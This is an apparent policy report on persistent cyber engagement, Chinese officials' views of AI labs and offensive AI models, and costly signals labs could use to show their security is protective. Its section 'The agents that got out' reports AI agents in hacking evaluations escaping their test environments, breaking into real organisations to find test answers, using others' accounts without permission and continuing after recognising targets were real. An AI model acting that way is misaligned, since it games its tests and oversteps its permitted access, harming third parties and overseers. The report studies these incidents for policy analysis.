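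Disrupting an attacker's machines means stopping them from working, whether or not they hold stolen files. On 6 November 2018, the day of the American midterm elections, Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that had posed as American voters online during the 2016 campaign. According to the Washington Post, the company stayed offline while officials counted the votes. Trump confirmed the operation in 2020. The disruption achieved its aim for a few days, and Russia is not known to have retaliated, but Russian influence campaigns continued.

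Private companies are not allowed to do anything like this to a foreign government's machines, but they can help start such an operation by coming forward when they are hacked. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, said in March 2026 that all the bureau's joint operations against Russian, Chinese and Iranian hacking capabilities began with a victim who came forward, according to CyberScoop.

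### Defend forward and persistent engagement

The midterm operation was an early use of a new policy, "defend forward". The Pentagon had adopted the phrase in September 2018, meaning "to disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", including activity well short of war. Lyu (2018), in *A Chinese Perspective on the Pentagon's Cyber Strategy*, contrasts this with the "active cyber defense" of the Pentagon's 2011 strategy, which aimed to stop intruders before they could affect the department's own networks. Nakasone described the new approach that August as "getting into our adversary's networks".

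Cyber Command carries this out under a doctrine called persistent engagement. Its teams work against foreign hackers all the time, rather than waiting for a serious attack and then deciding whether to respond. They search allies' networks, publish samples of hostile software so that others can block it, and sometimes break into the hackers' systems.

Much of the theory came from Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, and Richard Harknett, a political scientist who had spent a year at Cyber Command. In *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), they argued that threats of retaliation work badly against hackers. A nuclear deterrent succeeds if nobody uses the weapons, but states use their cyber capabilities every day. Each theft is too small to justify a war, but over years the thefts can together shift the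 balance of power. A state that only threatens retaliation will therefore keep losing, and the alternative is to contest each move as it happens.

Fischerkeller and Harknett expect this to be stabilising. Rivals in constant contact learn from experience what the other side will tolerate, and unspoken limits develop. Fischerkeller and Harknett call these limits "agreed competition". States may compete harder within them without coming closer to armed conflict. In their view, a state that holds back does not help, because rivals learn from its restraint that they can go further.

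Jason Healey argued for caution in *The Implications of Persistent (and Permanent) Engagement in Cyberspace* (2019). He accepted that pushing back might make rivals do less, but it might also make them do more, because they believe they are the ones responding. Iran, for example, built up its hacking forces after Stuxnet and then attacked American banks. If each government thinks the other started the conflict, each will treat the other's latest operation as a reason for its own next one. Healey wanted Washington to decide in advance what success would look like and to change course if attacks grew worse.

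The record since 2018 does not settle the argument. No cyber operation has started a war, as Fischerkeller and Harknett would expect, but China's campaigns have not shrunk either. The Council on Foreign Relations has published the view that offensive operations "cannot stop or even substantially diminish" them. The most worrying campaign is by Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for Chinese hackers who entered American power, water and transport networks, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a conflict. In February 2024 American agencies said that the hackers had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years, so they had got in by early 2019, when the policy of defending forward was only months old. These dates make it hard to read the campaign as proof that the policy failed, as some people do, or as China's response to it, as others might.

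Technology companies have also become uneasy as more governments adopt similar policies. *Going on the offensive* (Bogaciov, 2026), written for the industry coalition Cybersecurity Tech Accord, warns that regularly striking first could fuel escalation and weaken trust.

Fischerkeller and Harknett's theory depends on something close to distinguishability, because two states can work out limits through experience only if each understands the purpose of the other's operations. When a Russian troll farm lost its connection on election day, Russia could hardly mistake the meaning. The purpose of a silent intrusion into a Chinese military network is much less clear, since the network's owner might discover it years later and have to guess what it was for. So persistent engagement probably contributes most to stability when it is least covert, but entering a network to watch is nearly always covert.

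### How Chinese officials describe the policy

Chinese officials treat "defend forward" as a euphemism for attack. In June 2022 Tan Kefei, a defence ministry spokesman, said the Pentagon had moved from "actively defend" to a more offensive posture, and that attacking other countries under the guise of security could set off a cyber arms race (Jiang, 2022, *Defense military slams US for 'dangerous' cyber activity*). In April 2025 the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it had raised concerns with Washington about the Pentagon's authority to conduct offensive operations.

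China's Foreign Ministry objected more specifically in March 2026, after reports that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of Chinese power grids. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of "pre-positioning" in China's critical infrastructure and of asking technology companies to serve its military aims. If those reports were right, the companies that ask China to see their security as protective were discussing work unrelated to protecting model weights.

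Lyu, a Chinese analyst writing for an American audience, argues more carefully that other countries will feel less safe when the strongest cyber power takes a more offensive posture, whatever its reasons. She calls this a "security dilemma". She also notes that the 2018 strategy dropped the words "mitigate risks" and "control conflict escalation". She describes China's own idea of active defence as striking back only after an attack, whereas the Pentagon wanted to pre-empt one.

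That contrast is hard to reconcile with Volt Typhoon, which looks like preparation to strike first or at least very early. Beijing denies responsibility, and its statements are partly propaganda, since it has an incentive to call American operations aggressive while running its own. But nothing in those statements suggests that Chinese officials believe American intruders have defensive motives. Even Lyu, who explains the American reasoning fairly, finds the policy threatening.

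### A stolen copy on a rented server

Suppose thieves working for a rival state copy a lab's weights to a rented server in a third country, then to a machine in the rival state. The lab discovers the theft and learns the rented server's address from its own records. The lab still has the original, so what matters is whether anyone can remove the thieves' copy while it is their only one.

The defender has very little time to act. The lab's cap on outgoing data may have slowed the transfer to the rented server to months, but the server itself has no such cap. Over an ordinary connection of 1 gigabit per second, a 2-terabyte file would reach the rival state in about four and a half hours, and a version compressed to 500 gigabytes in just over one. Careful thieves would send each piece on as soon as it arrived, so the rented server would never hold the only copy.

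| **Response** | **Chance of taking away the only copy** | **Time needed** | **What the rival would conclude** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notify the host** | Fair if the file has not moved on, none afterwards | Hours, if the host cooperates | The lab has noticed the theft |
| **Ask for a court order** | Fair with an American host and a slow thief, poor otherwise | Days at home, often months abroad | The Americans are accusing it openly |
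| **Watch covertly** | None | Weeks or months, unless somebody already has access | It has found spies, who may be preparing an attack |
| **Delete** | Fair on the rented server, very poor in the rival state | Minutes once inside, but as long as watching to get in | The Americans have attacked it and may have access elsewhere |

The lab can notify the company hosting the server without asking anyone's permission. An honest host can disconnect the server within hours and keep its contents as evidence. But some hosts make a business of ignoring complaints, and one of those might warn its customer instead.

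A court order is stronger but slower. If the host is an American cloud company, a US warrant can reach data that it stores abroad. Otherwise the American authorities have to make a formal request to the other country for help, which is slow. A review group appointed by Obama found in 2013 that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Police can also ask their counterparts abroad to preserve data, which is much faster. This saves the evidence but does not stop the thieves from making another copy.

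Deleting the stolen weights from the rented server might work if the defender got there in time, but it would mean breaking into a machine in a country that had done nothing wrong. American officials argued about the same problem before Operation Glowing Symphony. China already complains about operations routed through third countries. In August 2025, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025) endorsed claims that the United States had attacked China through Germany, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands. A defender who follows stolen weights through a server in Singapore leaves much the same trail as an attacker who uses one to conceal where an attack comes from.

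Once the weights are in the rival state, deletion achieves very little. Suppose, generously, that American operators have an 80 percent chance of finding and erasing each copy, independently of the others. They would erase all the copies about a third of the time if there were five, and about a tenth of the time if there were ten. A single copy on a disk in a safe would reduce that chance to zero, and anyone who had spent years stealing a model would surely keep one. Criminals also keep copies. When British-led police took over the servers of the ransomware gang LockBit in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had paid the gang to delete it.

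A failed deletion also alerts the thieves that somebody was in their network, and they close the way in and check everything else. Their government can say with some justification that the Americans have attacked it, because the August memorandum counts destroying information on someone else's system as an "effects" operation and makes no exception for stolen property, even if the lab claims to own the file.

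After the first few hours, watching is the most useful of the four responses, though it recovers nothing, because it may provide information the others cannot. It may show how the thieves got in and whether they are still inside the lab, so the lab knows what to repair before it loses its next model. It may also show who received the weights, whether they have managed to run the model, and what they are using it for. If a rival's hackers are using it to find flaws in power stations, the stations' owners need to know.

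Nobody could tell an operation inside the attacker's systems from spying. To learn who has the weights and what they do with them, American operators would have to search the files and messages of a foreign military or intelligence unit, stay hidden for months, and keep access that would also let them delete files or sabotage systems. They would come across many other secrets, and the NSA has kept such material before. A Chinese officer who found them would be right to call it espionage, even if everyone involved cared only about the weights.

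The lab could get some of the benefit without breaking into the server. If the host is trustworthy, the lab or the police can ask it to leave the rented server running for a while and record who connects. This is closer to a hunt-forward operation than to an intrusion, because the owner of the machine has agreed. The records would show the next address in the chain and perhaps whether the thieves are still sending files. The drawback is that the weights may still be leaving the server while it stays online, so the lab would have to be fairly sure that the thieves already had a full copy elsewhere.

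## How have rival governments read the conduct of AI labs so far?

Nobody can work out from theory alone how Chinese officials see the conduct of AI labs, and there is little public evidence. Chinese officials have said a good deal about what American models can do but very little about how the labs protect those models.

### What China's security minister wrote

The clearest statement comes from Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. On 13 September 2026 he published a signed article in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, in both Chinese and English. He said they marked the point at which AI makes it much more efficient to find software flaws, write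 malicious software and turn both into weapons, and he called this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure.

Chen wrote that "some countries and organizations" can now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, link them into a route of attack, and complete complex hacking tasks, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and he gave no example of an attack. His fear is about capabilities, which Kello expects states to judge threats by.

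Chen listed the cyber threat second among six risks. The first was that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumours and stir up discontent. The others were espionage and data leaks, American technology controls and alleged monopolies, the use of algorithms in governing society, and AI's effect on military operations. As Martin describes them, none of the six concerned the guards, isolated networks or staff checks that labs use to protect model weights.

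Chen came closest when he criticized "closed-source ecosystems", in which developers keep their models' inner workings to themselves. Any lab that keeps its weights private has a closed model. But Chen seems to have objected because closed models keep technology from other countries. He also called AI an "international public good" and wanted poorer countries to have more of it. He did not suggest that labs were protecting their weights as a cover for spying.

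Western governments share Chen's concern about hacking. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced models could reshape cyber attack and defence within months. Chen didn't mention China's own use of AI for hacking, though he wrote only days after Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group was using Claude to look for zero-days. The group found several in a major security product, and Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

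### Other Chinese reactions

Chinese officials reportedly worried about Mythos in private before Chen did so in public. In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that they feared it could become an offensive cyber weapon, and that China had no access to it. Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos therefore looks different from Beijing, because it keeps a powerful hacking tool away from criminals but also leaves it in American hands.

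The Chinese security company NSFOCUS drew a similar conclusion in May. Its *Security Plan for AI Threats* (2026) states that Mythos is closed to the public as a "strategic resource" because it can find zero-days. Anthropic had cited the danger of misuse, so NSFOCUS interpreted a safety precaution as a sign of strategic value. NSFOCUS sells protection against zero-day attacks and profits from alarming language, but its phrase is close to Feith's "strategic national assets".

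Other Chinese institutions have responded by building their own capabilities. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report from June, describes security companies and elite state universities developing AI systems and training specialists for attack as well as defence. This looks like a security dilemma, in which Anthropic gives Mythos to defenders, Chinese institutions respond by improving their ability to attack, and Americans then have more to fear.

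They may have been planning to do so anyway. The Chinese firm 360 said its AI had found about 1,000 previously unknown flaws, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. 360 made the claim soon after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, so it had probably started the work long before. Mythos may have given Chinese institutions a better argument for funding they already wanted.

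Public writing by Chinese officers or scholars about AI labs' security measures is hard to find. Lyu found the "defend forward" policy threatening, but was writing about the Pentagon.

### How Americans see Chinese labs

American comment on Chinese labs also covers what their models can do and how they came to do it, but not how a lab like DeepSeek guards its servers. The NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which is a complaint about how the companies obtained their abilities. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish, which is roughly Chen's fear in reverse. Others doubt that the Chinese labs are an imminent threat. Pukar Hamal, who runs an AI company, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacked the advanced chips and data to compete at the frontier.

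One reason may be that Chinese labs release the weights of many of their models, so they have less to guard. Martin notes that foreign analysts see these releases partly as an effort to spread Chinese technology and influence technical standards abroad. Beijing, meanwhile, treats American labs that keep their weights private as monopolists. If both choices look suspicious, a wary rival can learn very little about a lab's intentions from its policy on weights.

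### What the locks protect

The same security measures attract more outside interest when they protect a weapon than when they protect an ordinary product, and Claude Mythos is closer to a weapon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* reports that engineers could leave the model to work overnight and wake up to "a complete, working exploit", meaning code that uses a flaw to break into a system.

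Anthropic set up Project Glasswing instead of releasing Mythos Preview in April 2026. The project lets selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers do. The first members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. By June the programme had reached about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.5-Cyber, offering it to defenders as a limited preview in May, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

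Glasswing protects China to some extent, because Chinese users can install the fixes that Microsoft or Apple releases. But finding flaws is now faster than fixing them, as Anthropic has pointed out. Until a fix comes out, an American company and perhaps some of its partners know of a flaw in software that Chinese ministries may be running. One of those partners is NATO, a military alliance. No report suggests that NATO has exploited such a flaw, but a Chinese official would have no way to check.

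Anthropic's reported work with the NSA is more troubling for a Chinese reader. In April Axios reported that the agency was using Mythos Preview, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Engineers Deploy Inside NSA to Run Mythos Cyber AI*. In early June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper that the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran, according to Paganini's *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (2026). It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up and adapted the model. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For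 Cyberattacks* (2026).

Many outlets repeated the Financial Times story, which makes it look better supported than it is, because all of their versions rely on the newspaper's anonymous sources. Some also made its claims stronger. The full headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* presents China and Iran as current targets, while the text mentions them only as places where the NSA could use the model. The account of engineers at the NSA is specific and came from more than one person, so it is probably right. It is unknown whether anyone has used Mythos to break into a Chinese network.

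Chinese officials are unlikely to wait for proof that the NSA uses Mythos against China. If it does, the model's weights are part of a weapon and the guards at Anthropic are protecting it. The guards are no more able to hurt China than before, but China has a stronger reason to hope they fail. The report also makes the lab harder to distinguish from the government. A Chinese official who reads Rosen and Covino's proposal for the NSA to help the labs now has reason to think that the labs already help the NSA.

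Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is real evidence that the company is not simply an arm of the state. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and tried to cut it out of contracts because the company wanted to limit the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. Anthropic was fighting this in court when the Financial Times published its story. But the dispute would not reassure Beijing much, since neither limit would obviously stop the NSA from using Mythos to break into a Chinese ministry.

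### The agents that got out

In July 2026 an American lab's models, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The company announced on 16 July that an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, had got into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agent entered through a malicious dataset, collected login details and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend.

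Hugging Face's staff had a record of more than 17,000 events, but they could not tell which model was behind the attack. They called the attack a campaign and reported it to law enforcement. They first tried to analyse the record with commercial models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. They then turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Zhipu that they could run on their own machines.

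On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking ability in a supposedly isolated environment, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to get them. They also used accounts on other services without permission, one to relay traffic and another to store data.

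OpenAI gave a fuller account in August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The main break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect its models to it until 20 July. By then, Hugging Face had spent about a week investigating what looked like a hostile campaign. OpenAI called the incident a warning that AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The security firm CrowdStrike helped check the network activity, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour, so the evidence that this was an accident does not come only from OpenAI.

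The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own tests. The company found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In one case the invented target had the same name as a real company. Claude took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data, and it carried on after recognising that the system was real. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran the code within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to get further into a security company. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one,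 then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faulty test arrangements, but also criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the company later found a case from January 2026 in a batch of records its first review had missed.

Anthropic discovered the first three incidents in late July, though the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. If a foreign government had asked Anthropic in June whether its models had broken into anyone's network, it would have said no in good faith and been wrong. A rival government therefore has to doubt whether a lab knows what its models have done, as well as whether it is being honest.

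The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details, including whether the models hit any organisations in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could begin that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers tests like these.

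The Commission is treating the break-ins as possible failures to manage risk, not as American espionage. But the EU is not a rival of the United States in the way China is, and it can make the companies answer its questions. A Chinese agency would find it harder to compel answers and would have less reason to believe them.

### Accident or operation?

If a Chinese agency found such an agent in a government network, it would have several clues, but a spy could leave most of the same traces.

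| **What the agency finds** | **Why it suggests an accident** | **Why it could still be an operation** |
|---|---|---|
| **A search for the answers to a test** | A spy has no use for them | A spy could add the search as a cover story |
| **Scans of thousands of machines** | Careful spies avoid attention | A cheap automated campaign can afford to attract it |
| **Traffic relayed through strangers' accounts** | OpenAI's models did this unprompted | State hackers do it all the time |
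| **A lab that accepts the blame** | Companies rarely confess to break-ins they did not commit | A government could ask a lab to cover for it |

Mythos 5 broke into a company during a test, and the NSA reportedly uses Mythos for its own purposes. A Chinese investigator who recognised the model's habits in an intrusion would therefore be unable to tell, from those habits alone, whether a lab test or the NSA was responsible.

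The agency can't get the best evidence, which is the reasoning the model wrote down as it worked. OpenAI and Anthropic relied partly on such records to work out what their models were trying to do, but the victim sees only the commands that arrive on its machines. The lab under suspicion holds the record that could prove an accident, and may not read it until somebody else complains.

The agency's conclusion would therefore depend heavily on what it believed beforehand. Suppose its officials initially think an operation is nine times as likely as an accident. They then find that the agent was looking for test answers, which they consider 16 times more likely after an accident than after an operation. Dividing 9 by 16 gives odds of about 0.56 to 1, or a 36 percent chance that the Americans did it on purpose. In a crisis, the same officials might start at 50 to 1, and the same evidence would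 leave them 76 percent sure of an operation. In this invented example, evidence that leads officials to think an accident more likely in a quiet month could fail to prevent a confrontation in a tense one.

The July incidents make both mistakes easier to make. Before them, few officials would have believed that a model had broken into a network to cheat on a test. Now both an honest lab and an intelligence agency that needs an excuse can point to precedents.

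Chinese officials do recognise that AI systems can act without orders. The day after Chen's article appeared, the internet regulator published a new version of its AI guidance, which focuses on autonomous agents and treats "loss of control" as a core risk. It is unclear whether the Ministry of State Security would consider that possibility if it found an American agent in one of its own networks.

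### How much the evidence is worth

Chen had reasons to write as he did, whatever he privately believed. His ministry gains money and authority when people fear foreign technology, and he was arguing for stronger controls on AI at home. Yet he did not make the obvious accusation, although the Financial Times story had been public for three months. Perhaps his ministry had found no sign of Mythos in Chinese networks. Or it may have found something and chosen to keep watching, as spy services often do.

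The private fears Stan described are better evidence in one way, because officials did not express them for effect, but they reached the public second-hand. The build-up at Chinese companies and universities is harder to dismiss than a speech because it costs money. But a government that wanted to attack others would pay for the same things as one that was afraid.

Chinese officials' silence about the labs' security measures is just as hard to interpret. They may find guarded buildings and data caps harmless, or know too little about them to have a view. The measures may also frustrate them, in which case they would be unlikely to say so, because complaining would suggest they had been trying to steal from the labs.

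Anthropic withheld Mythos because of what it could do, so nobody can tell from China's reaction how much of the alarm was about the model and how much was about the security around it. A clearer test would be a lab that greatly strengthened its security without a more dangerous model to protect. If Chinese officials reacted to that, the security would be the likely cause, but labs tend to add protections when their models become more capable.

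## How could a lab or its government show that its security is only protective?

Chinese officials would learn nothing if an American lab told them that its guards, network searches and customer monitoring exist only to protect it, because a lab that was secretly helping the NSA break into Chinese networks would say the same. As Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a state that wants to show it means no harm has to do something a hostile state would be unlikely to do, and the same goes for a lab.

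### What an observer learns from an act

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much an act should change an observer's mind. In an invented example, Chinese officials think there is a 40 percent chance that the United States is hostile and a 60 percent chance that it is a security-seeking state. They can picture this as 100 possible versions of the United States, 40 of them hostile.

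The officials learn that American labs have hardened their buildings and networks. If 95 percent of both hostile and security-seeking states would do this, then 38 of the 40 hostile versions and 57 of the 60 peaceful ones fit the evidence. The hostile share is still 40 percent, so the officials should not change their estimate. Yoder makes a similar point about weapons. When defence is cheaper than attack, observers learn little from a state's investment in defence, because many hostile states would invest in it too.

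Next, the officials find an American intruder in a government network. Suppose 80 percent of hostile states break into their rivals' networks, and 50 percent of security-seeking states do too, for the defensive reasons that Buchanan describes. That leaves 32 hostile versions and 30 peaceful ones, so the estimate rises to about 52 percent. If the officials could instead establish that no American had broken in, 8 hostile versions and 30 peaceful ones would remain, and the estimate would fall to about 21 percent.

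| **What the officials learn** | **Hostile states that fit** | **Security-seeking states that fit** | **New chance that the US is hostile** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington declares peaceful aims** | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| **Labs have hardened their sites** | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| **An American intruder is in the network** | 80% | 50% | 52% |
| **There is certainly no intruder** | 20% | 50% | 21% |
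| **A search that misses half of all intruders finds none** | 60% | 75% | 35% |
| **A search that misses nine in ten finds none** | 92% | 95% | 39% |

In practice nobody can be certain that a large network is free of intruders. If the officials' tools miss half of all intruders and they find none, the estimate falls only to 35 percent, because 16 hostile and 15 peaceful versions may have intruders who escaped notice. If the tools miss nine in ten, the estimate barely changes. Washington could stay out of Chinese networks for years, weakening its own defence somewhat, and still give Beijing almost no reassurance, because Beijing would have little way to check that it had stayed out.

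Discovering an intruder raises the estimate by only 12 points because many security-seeking states intrude. If Chinese officials wrongly believed that only 10 percent of such states did, the same discovery would raise the estimate to 84 percent. In the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, Lindsay suggested that awareness of the cybersecurity dilemma may help to disarm it, and Buchanan agreed. In this example, that awareness lowers the estimate by 32 points without requiring either side to give up anything.

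If officials see a shielded building and cannot tell what it is for, they should keep their estimate of the risk at 40 percent, because they have learned nothing new. Jervis thought that states in this position tend to assume the worst. Glaser argues in a note to *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that assuming the worst is a logical mistake and can lead to needlessly provocative policies. A government can take precautions against a 40 percent risk without treating it as a certainty.

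### Signals that a hostile state would avoid

A credible signal has to be costly for a hostile state to fake, but it need not cost an honest state anything. *Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. A developer that publicly promises to test its models ties its own hands, because it will face consequences if it breaks the promise. One that builds expensive testing facilities spends the money at the start, whatever it does later. Keeping track of the chips in a data centre incurs costs in instalments. Investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret can be a reducible cost, which the developer bears at the start but can partly recover through its later conduct.

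Money spent upfront is a poor signal of peaceful intent if a hostile state has a great deal to gain from looking harmless. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. A hostile United States would want even more than a peaceful one to avoid a preventive attack, because an attack could end its chance to dominate everyone. It would therefore spend the same money and wait. Patell and Guest think costs that depend on later behaviour are more promising, such as assets that the United States would place in escrow and lose if it broke its word.

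Escrow would be hard to apply to spying, because someone would have to prove an intrusion before anyone forfeited the money. But a lab that wants to show its security is protective has an easier task than the one Patell and Guest describe. A hostile state gains far less by disguising a few intrusions than by disguising a plan for world domination, so a smaller sacrifice might deter it from trying. The lab also doesn't have to convince its rival completely, since making the rival a little less worried may be enough.

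Yoder argues that good intentions are also harder to show when a state is growing stronger. A rising state with hostile aims will often cooperate while it is weak, because open hostility would provoke others to stop its rise. In the early 2000s China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but some American observers noted that even a hostile China would have behaved that way to keep growing. If AI is making the United States stronger, Chinese officials can reason the same way about American restraint.

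Honest states also hesitate to send the most effective signals. Glaser and others have suggested that a state can show it is peaceful by cutting its forces or buying mainly defensive ones, but this leaves it more exposed if it has misjudged its rival. An American government that gave up intrusions would lose warnings like the ones it got from BYZANTINE CANDOR, so Beijing can't conclude much from Washington's refusal to stop intruding.

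Kydd (2000) offers a way around this in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. Trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model as a game in which two states meet twice and each time choose whether to cooperate. A security-seeking state gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation. A hostile state gets 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits the other. Either type loses 1 point if it is exploited, and both get nothing if neither cooperates. If the first meeting has lower stakes than the second, all its points shrink in proportion.

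If each side sees only a 20 percent chance that the other is security-seeking, then with these payoffs a hostile state prefers to cheat straight away when the first meeting is worth more than 40 percent as much as the second. When it is worth less, the hostile state does better by feigning goodwill and cheating later. A security-seeking state will risk cooperating as long as the first meeting is worth less than about 67 percent as much as the second. Between 40 and 67 percent, only security-seeking states cooperate, so they can recognise each other. If each side sees only a 10 percent chance, the limits are 20 and 25 percent. Kydd concludes that a suitable first step always exists, however little the two sides trust each other, but at 10 percent that step is small and hard to find.

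Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. Players built trust best when the first round had middling stakes, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was much smaller than the model predicts. Many pairs of well-meaning players still failed to cooperate, and low trust at the start hurt more than the model predicts. Each player also saw what the other had done before the second round began. Governments lack that advantage, because when one promises to stay out of its rival's networks, the rival may never see whether it has done so.

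### What a lab can offer

Labs and governments have at least six ways to reassure a rival, which differ in cost, visibility and fakeability. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI developers signal good intentions, uses "fakeability" to mean how easily somebody can send a signal without doing what it stands for.

| | **Cost to an honest sender** | **What the rival can see** | **How a hostile sender could fake it** |
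|---|---|---|---|
| **Published security standards** | Low, apart from hints to thieves | The text | Publish the same text |
| **Pledge not to enter others' systems** | Low for a lab, high for a spy agency | The promise, and any breach that comes to light | Promise, and hide the breaches |
| **Independent audits** | Moderate | The auditor's report | Keep secret work away from the auditor |
| **Disclosing software flaws** | High if the flaws are useful | The flaws disclosed, but not those held back | Give up the least useful flaws |
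| **Incident hotline** | Very low | The messages | Send false ones |
| **UN norm on response teams** | Low | Misuse that comes to light | Quietly pass the team's findings to spies |

Publishing a lab's security standards is weak evidence that its security is only protective, since a hostile lab could publish the same document. Publication can still help, because a Chinese analyst who knows that the standards require windowless, shielded buildings has an innocent explanation when one appears in a satellite image. The document would be more informative if the lab also stated what it sends to American agencies, how often, and whether this includes the contents of customers' conversations. A false statement about these details would be riskier for the lab than a vague one, because former employees and courts could expose it.

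A pledge not to enter other people's systems adds little where American law already forbids companies from doing so. It would mean more if the lab also promised not to join the programme that Trump created in August 2026, under which vetted companies may break into foreign criminals' computers, and not to suggest targets to participating companies. A lab that wanted to keep those options would be reluctant to sign. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord is a loose precedent. Its founding members, including Microsoft, promised in 2018 not to help governments attack innocent citizens and businesses, but nobody inspects the signatories, and the word "innocent" is open to interpretation.

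Whoever signs such a pledge must also fear punishment for breaking it. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish them at all. American voters probably would not mind if a lab had deceived Beijing. Its customers in Europe and Asia might, because a company that lied about breaking into Chinese networks could also be lying about breaking into theirs. A lab with large foreign sales therefore has a lot to lose. But a lab can break its word without knowing it, as Anthropic would have done if it had made such a pledge before discovering its models' break-ins.

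Independent audits could make a pledge more believable. Illinois is the first American state to require them of large AI developers, every year from 2028. Their value to a foreign government will depend on what the auditors examine and publish. To check that a lab's security is only protective, an auditor would look at the lab's outgoing connections, its contracts with security firms and intelligence agencies, and its rules for what staff may do on machines the lab does not own. An auditor with that access could judge this far better than a Chinese official searching Chinese networks for intruders.

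Still, auditors miss things, and Anthropic overlooked one of the break-ins by its models when it first reviewed its own tests. An outside auditor would also need a security clearance to see any secret work for the government, and could not publish what it found. Chinese officials would have little faith in an American firm hired by a lab. They might trust an auditor from a neutral country more, but the lab would then be opening its most sensitive systems to foreigners, which its security is supposed to prevent.

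### What a government can offer

A government has more to give up than a lab, so it can send stronger signals. Buchanan recommends that states report zero-days to software makers and support stronger encryption. A hostile state would lose more by reporting a zero-day than a defensive state would, so the signal passes Yoder's test.

A rival sees only the flaws an agency reports. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but not how many it had used before disclosing them. The US government later reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it had kept, and it could have kept the most useful ones. Disclosure would be a stronger signal if the government published the number of flaws it kept as well as the number it disclosed, and set a deadline for disclosing everything it held, though outsiders would still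 have to trust the figures.

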